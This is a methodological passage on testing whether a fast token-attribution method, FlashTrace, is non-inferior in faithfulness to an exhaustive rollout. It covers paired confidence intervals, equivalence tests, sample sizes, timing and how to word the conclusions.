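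How much pairing helps depends on how closely the two methods' scores rise and fall together. If $s_F$ and $s_R$ are the standard deviations of the fast method's and the rollout's scores, and *r* is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the differences is

$$s_d = \sqrt{s_F^2 + s_R^2 - 2\,r\,s_F\,s_R}$$

The interval for the average loss $\bar d$ over *n* questions is then

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

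where *t* is about 1.66 for a 90% interval with 100 questions. The examples below use FlashTrace's loss of 0.012 and assume that each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. The correlations are also assumptions.

| Assumed correlation | Standard deviation of the differences | 90% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | −0.011 to 0.035 |
| 0.875 | 0.05 | 0.004 to 0.020 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.014 |

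Every row has the same two averages, but they are consistent with anything from no detectable loss to a precisely measured one. Readers can't tell which from the averages, even with separate error bars for each method. A 100-line file of paired scores would let anyone calculate the interval for the difference. The scores need enough decimal places, because rounding the two averages to three places can change their difference by up to 0.001.

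The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions share a passage, the researcher should treat them as a group, for example by resampling whole passages in a bootstrap. The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. The loss might also change if the model wrote its reasoning again, and measuring that variation would require several responses per question.

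### Why a non-significant difference isn't a match

A nonsignificant difference between the two averages doesn't show that the methods are equal, though it is commonly treated that way, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them only a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

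The same could happen with attribution scores. If the differences between FlashTrace and the rollout had a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval for the loss would run from −0.008 to 0.032. The difference wouldn't be significant, but the true loss could be larger than the rollout's gain over IFR. A smaller experiment would make a non-significant result more likely, so researchers who use this shortcut benefit from testing fewer questions.

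Several non-significant results don't show that two methods are equally faithful either. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, of which only five found a statistically significant benefit. Combining the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. A fast method that loses a little faithfulness on each of ten datasets may likewise have a clear loss overall, so researchers should combine the paired differences before reporting that they found no loss.

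### Testing against the margin

A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher needs data that make this implausible. A small or noisy experiment therefore makes it harder to support the claim that the loss is within the margin. *Non-inferiority trials* explains that the test can be one-sided because only a loss matters.

For equivalence, Lakens recommends two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin $\delta$, and the other asks the same about a gain:

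$$t_{\text{loss}} = \frac{\bar d - \delta}{s_d / \sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{gain}} = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 questions and the usual 5% error rate, the methods are equivalent within the margin if $t_{\text{loss}}$ is below −1.66 and $t_{\text{gain}}$ is above 1.66. Non-inferiority needs only the test against a loss.

Lakens applies the procedure to a replication of an experiment in which exposure to organic food seemed to make people's moral judgements harsher. In the replication, the two groups' average judgements differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had set bounds of 0.384 points in either direction, based on what the original experiment could have detected. Both tests passed, so the data ruled out effects larger than 0.384 points, though no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero.

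Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end. Many medical researchers use a stricter 2.5% for each test, which corresponds to a 95% interval. The report should include the interval's level, since Aberegg and colleagues found that switching to a 95% interval changed the conclusion of five comparisons, each time to the disadvantage of the new treatment.

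For FlashTrace on MoreHopQA, with 100 pairs, a loss of 0.012 and the illustrative margin of 0.015, the verdict depends on the unpublished spread:

| Assumed standard deviation of the differences | 90% interval | $t_{\text{loss}}$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004 to 0.020 | −0.6 | Measurably worse, and non-inferiority not shown |
| 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.014 | −3.0 | Measurably worse, but within the margin |

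With the smaller spread, FlashTrace is both significantly worse than the rollout and non-inferior to it. Both can be true because a loss can be real and still be small enough to accept. Conversely, a noisy experiment can show no significant difference and still not rule out a large loss.

The average loss can be within the margin even when the loss on some questions is large. If the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the loss exceeds 0.05 on about 22% of questions, but with a standard deviation of 0.01 it almost never does. Authors should therefore publish the share of questions with a large loss alongside the average.

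### How many questions to test

The number of questions needed depends on how far the true loss is from the margin. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, it is approximately

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\, s_d}{\delta - \text{true loss}}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a margin of 0.015, this gives:

| True loss | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 70 |
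| 0.006 | about 190 |
| 0.009 | about 430 |
| 0.012 | about 1,700 |

One hundred questions would be enough if FlashTrace had no true loss. If its true loss is 0.012, they give only about a 15% chance of showing that the loss is below 0.015. With a standard deviation of 0.01, about 70 questions would be enough even at a true loss of 0.012. A pilot on separate questions can estimate the standard deviation before the researcher chooses a sample size.

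MoreHopQA has only 1,118 human-verified questions, so a test that needs 1,700 would require a second dataset or a wider margin. Using all 1,118 would still raise the chance of success from 15% to about 64%. Pan and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, but they point out that RISE and MAS don't require this. At 11.2 seconds per question, the rollout could attribute all 1,118 in about three and a half hours. The deletion tests for both methods would need about 45,000 more model runs in total.

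### Reporting the cost

Even a small loss is worth accepting only if the fast method has some other advantage. In 11% of the medical trials that Aberegg and colleagues studied, the researchers stated no advantage of the new treatment, and none was apparent. Papers on fast attribution rarely leave out the advantage, which is speed, but speedups can be as hard to interpret as faithfulness scores.

Authors should run both methods on the same hardware and the same texts, and implement them with equal care. For the rollout, this means computing each row of the table once and reusing it for every hop. Authors should also state the lengths of the prompt, reasoning and answer, the number of hops, and whether the reported time includes running the model on the text.

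Liang and colleagues describe a timing procedure that others could copy. They timed the complete attribution call, from the input to the finished scores. They first ran each method once on each of 16 examples as a warm-up, because a first run often includes setup work that later runs skip. They then ran each method three more times per example, rotating the order so that neither method always went first. They took the median time for each example and added the medians, so their published totals cover all 16 examples, each of which took less than a second. They also stated that their peak memory figures included the model's weights.

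Measurements at several lengths show whether a speedup will hold on other texts. Pan and colleagues timed methods at six lengths from 10 to 5,000 tokens. They first varied the prompt while keeping the generated text at 100 tokens, then did the reverse. This separates the effect of prompt length from that of generation length, but many real tasks combine a long prompt with long reasoning, so a few tests should lengthen both. For the exhaustive rollout on MoreHopQA, they give a single time and don't state the length of the texts.

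Times also vary between runs. Pan and colleagues reported an average of just under 2 seconds, with a spread of ±0.27 seconds, over five runs of FlashTrace with stored attention weights. With that much variation, a difference of a tenth of a second could easily be noise.

If a method runs out of memory on some texts, authors should report how many, and compare speed and faithfulness only on texts that both methods can finish. Otherwise the slower method's average will cover only the shorter texts. In a more extreme case, integrated gradients ran out of memory on most of Pan and colleagues' long-text examples, so they gave it no faithfulness score and warned readers not to interpret its position on the chart as one.

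Finally, a single speedup figure for several texts should be clearly defined. Suppose the rollout takes 2 seconds on a short text and 100 on a long one, while the fast method takes 1 and 5. The speedups are 2 and 20, which average 11, but the total time falls from 102 seconds to 6, a speedup of 17. The speedup in total time is more useful for planning a large job, while someone with one text to explain will learn more from the separate times.

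### Breaking down the loss

An average can hide a large loss on long texts, where people most need a fast method. If FlashTrace lost 0.004 in faithfulness on 80 questions with short reasoning and 0.044 on 20 with long reasoning, its average loss would be 0.012. A user with long texts would lose nearly four times that much.

Pan and colleagues broke down their results by reasoning length but left out the rollout. A test of the approximation should plot the paired difference between the approximation and the rollout against length, because a small change in the gap is hard to see when the two are plotted as separate curves.

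Small groups produce wide intervals. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a group of 20 questions gives a 90% interval of about 0.019 either side of its average, which is wider than the loss. A researcher can include more long texts from the start, or fit a line to the losses on all questions and report how much the loss changes per 1,000 reasoning tokens. The line can miss a sudden rise at some length, so the chart should also show the individual points.

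Researchers should also report the gap by type of evidence, since Pan and colleagues expect FlashTrace to do less well when evidence is spread over many tokens. MoreHopQA already mixes several kinds of reasoning, so breaking the results down by type would need no new labels. RULER's retrieval tasks vary the number of facts requested, so they would show whether the loss grows as the evidence becomes more scattered. For diffuse evidence, researchers would need another task, such as judging the tone of a long letter.

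These groups have to be fixed in advance, because a researcher who tries enough of them will eventually find one where the methods look equal. In a group with few questions, a non-significant difference isn't enough to support a claim of non-inferiority.

### Matching the wording to the result

The table below uses a margin of 0.015 on RISE and shows losses as positive numbers. The 90% interval is used to judge whether the loss is within the margin. A claim that one method is better or worse should also hold with the usual 95% interval.

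| Result | Example of a 90% interval | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gain | −0.012 to −0.004 | "More faithful than the rollout on this test" |
| No clear difference, and large gains and losses ruled out | −0.006 to 0.008 | "Equivalent to the rollout within 0.015" |
| Clear loss, but within the margin | 0.010 to 0.014 | "Slightly less faithful, by less than our margin of 0.015" |
| Clear loss that may exceed the margin | 0.004 to 0.020 | "Less faithful; we can't rule out a loss above 0.015" |
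| No clear difference, and a large loss still possible | −0.005 to 0.029 | "Inconclusive" |
| Loss larger than the margin | 0.018 to 0.030 | "Less faithful by more than our margin of 0.015" |
| Two averages without an interval | None | "Scored 0.012 worse on average", with the saving beside it |

A report could reasonably use "matches" for the equivalent result if it gives the margin in the same sentence. Lakens similarly asks authors who write "statistically equivalent" in an abstract to include the bounds they used. Even then, the claim covers only the measure and texts they tested, and two methods with equal RISE scores can highlight different tokens.

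The FlashTrace comparison belongs in the last row of the table. An accurate summary would be:

> On about 100 MoreHopQA questions, FlashTrace with one hop took 0.72 seconds and the exhaustive rollout took 11.2. FlashTrace scored 0.012 worse on both metrics, keeping 60% of the rollout's improvement over IFR on RISE and 66% on MAS. We set no margin in advance and calculated no confidence interval, so we don't claim that the methods are equally faithful.
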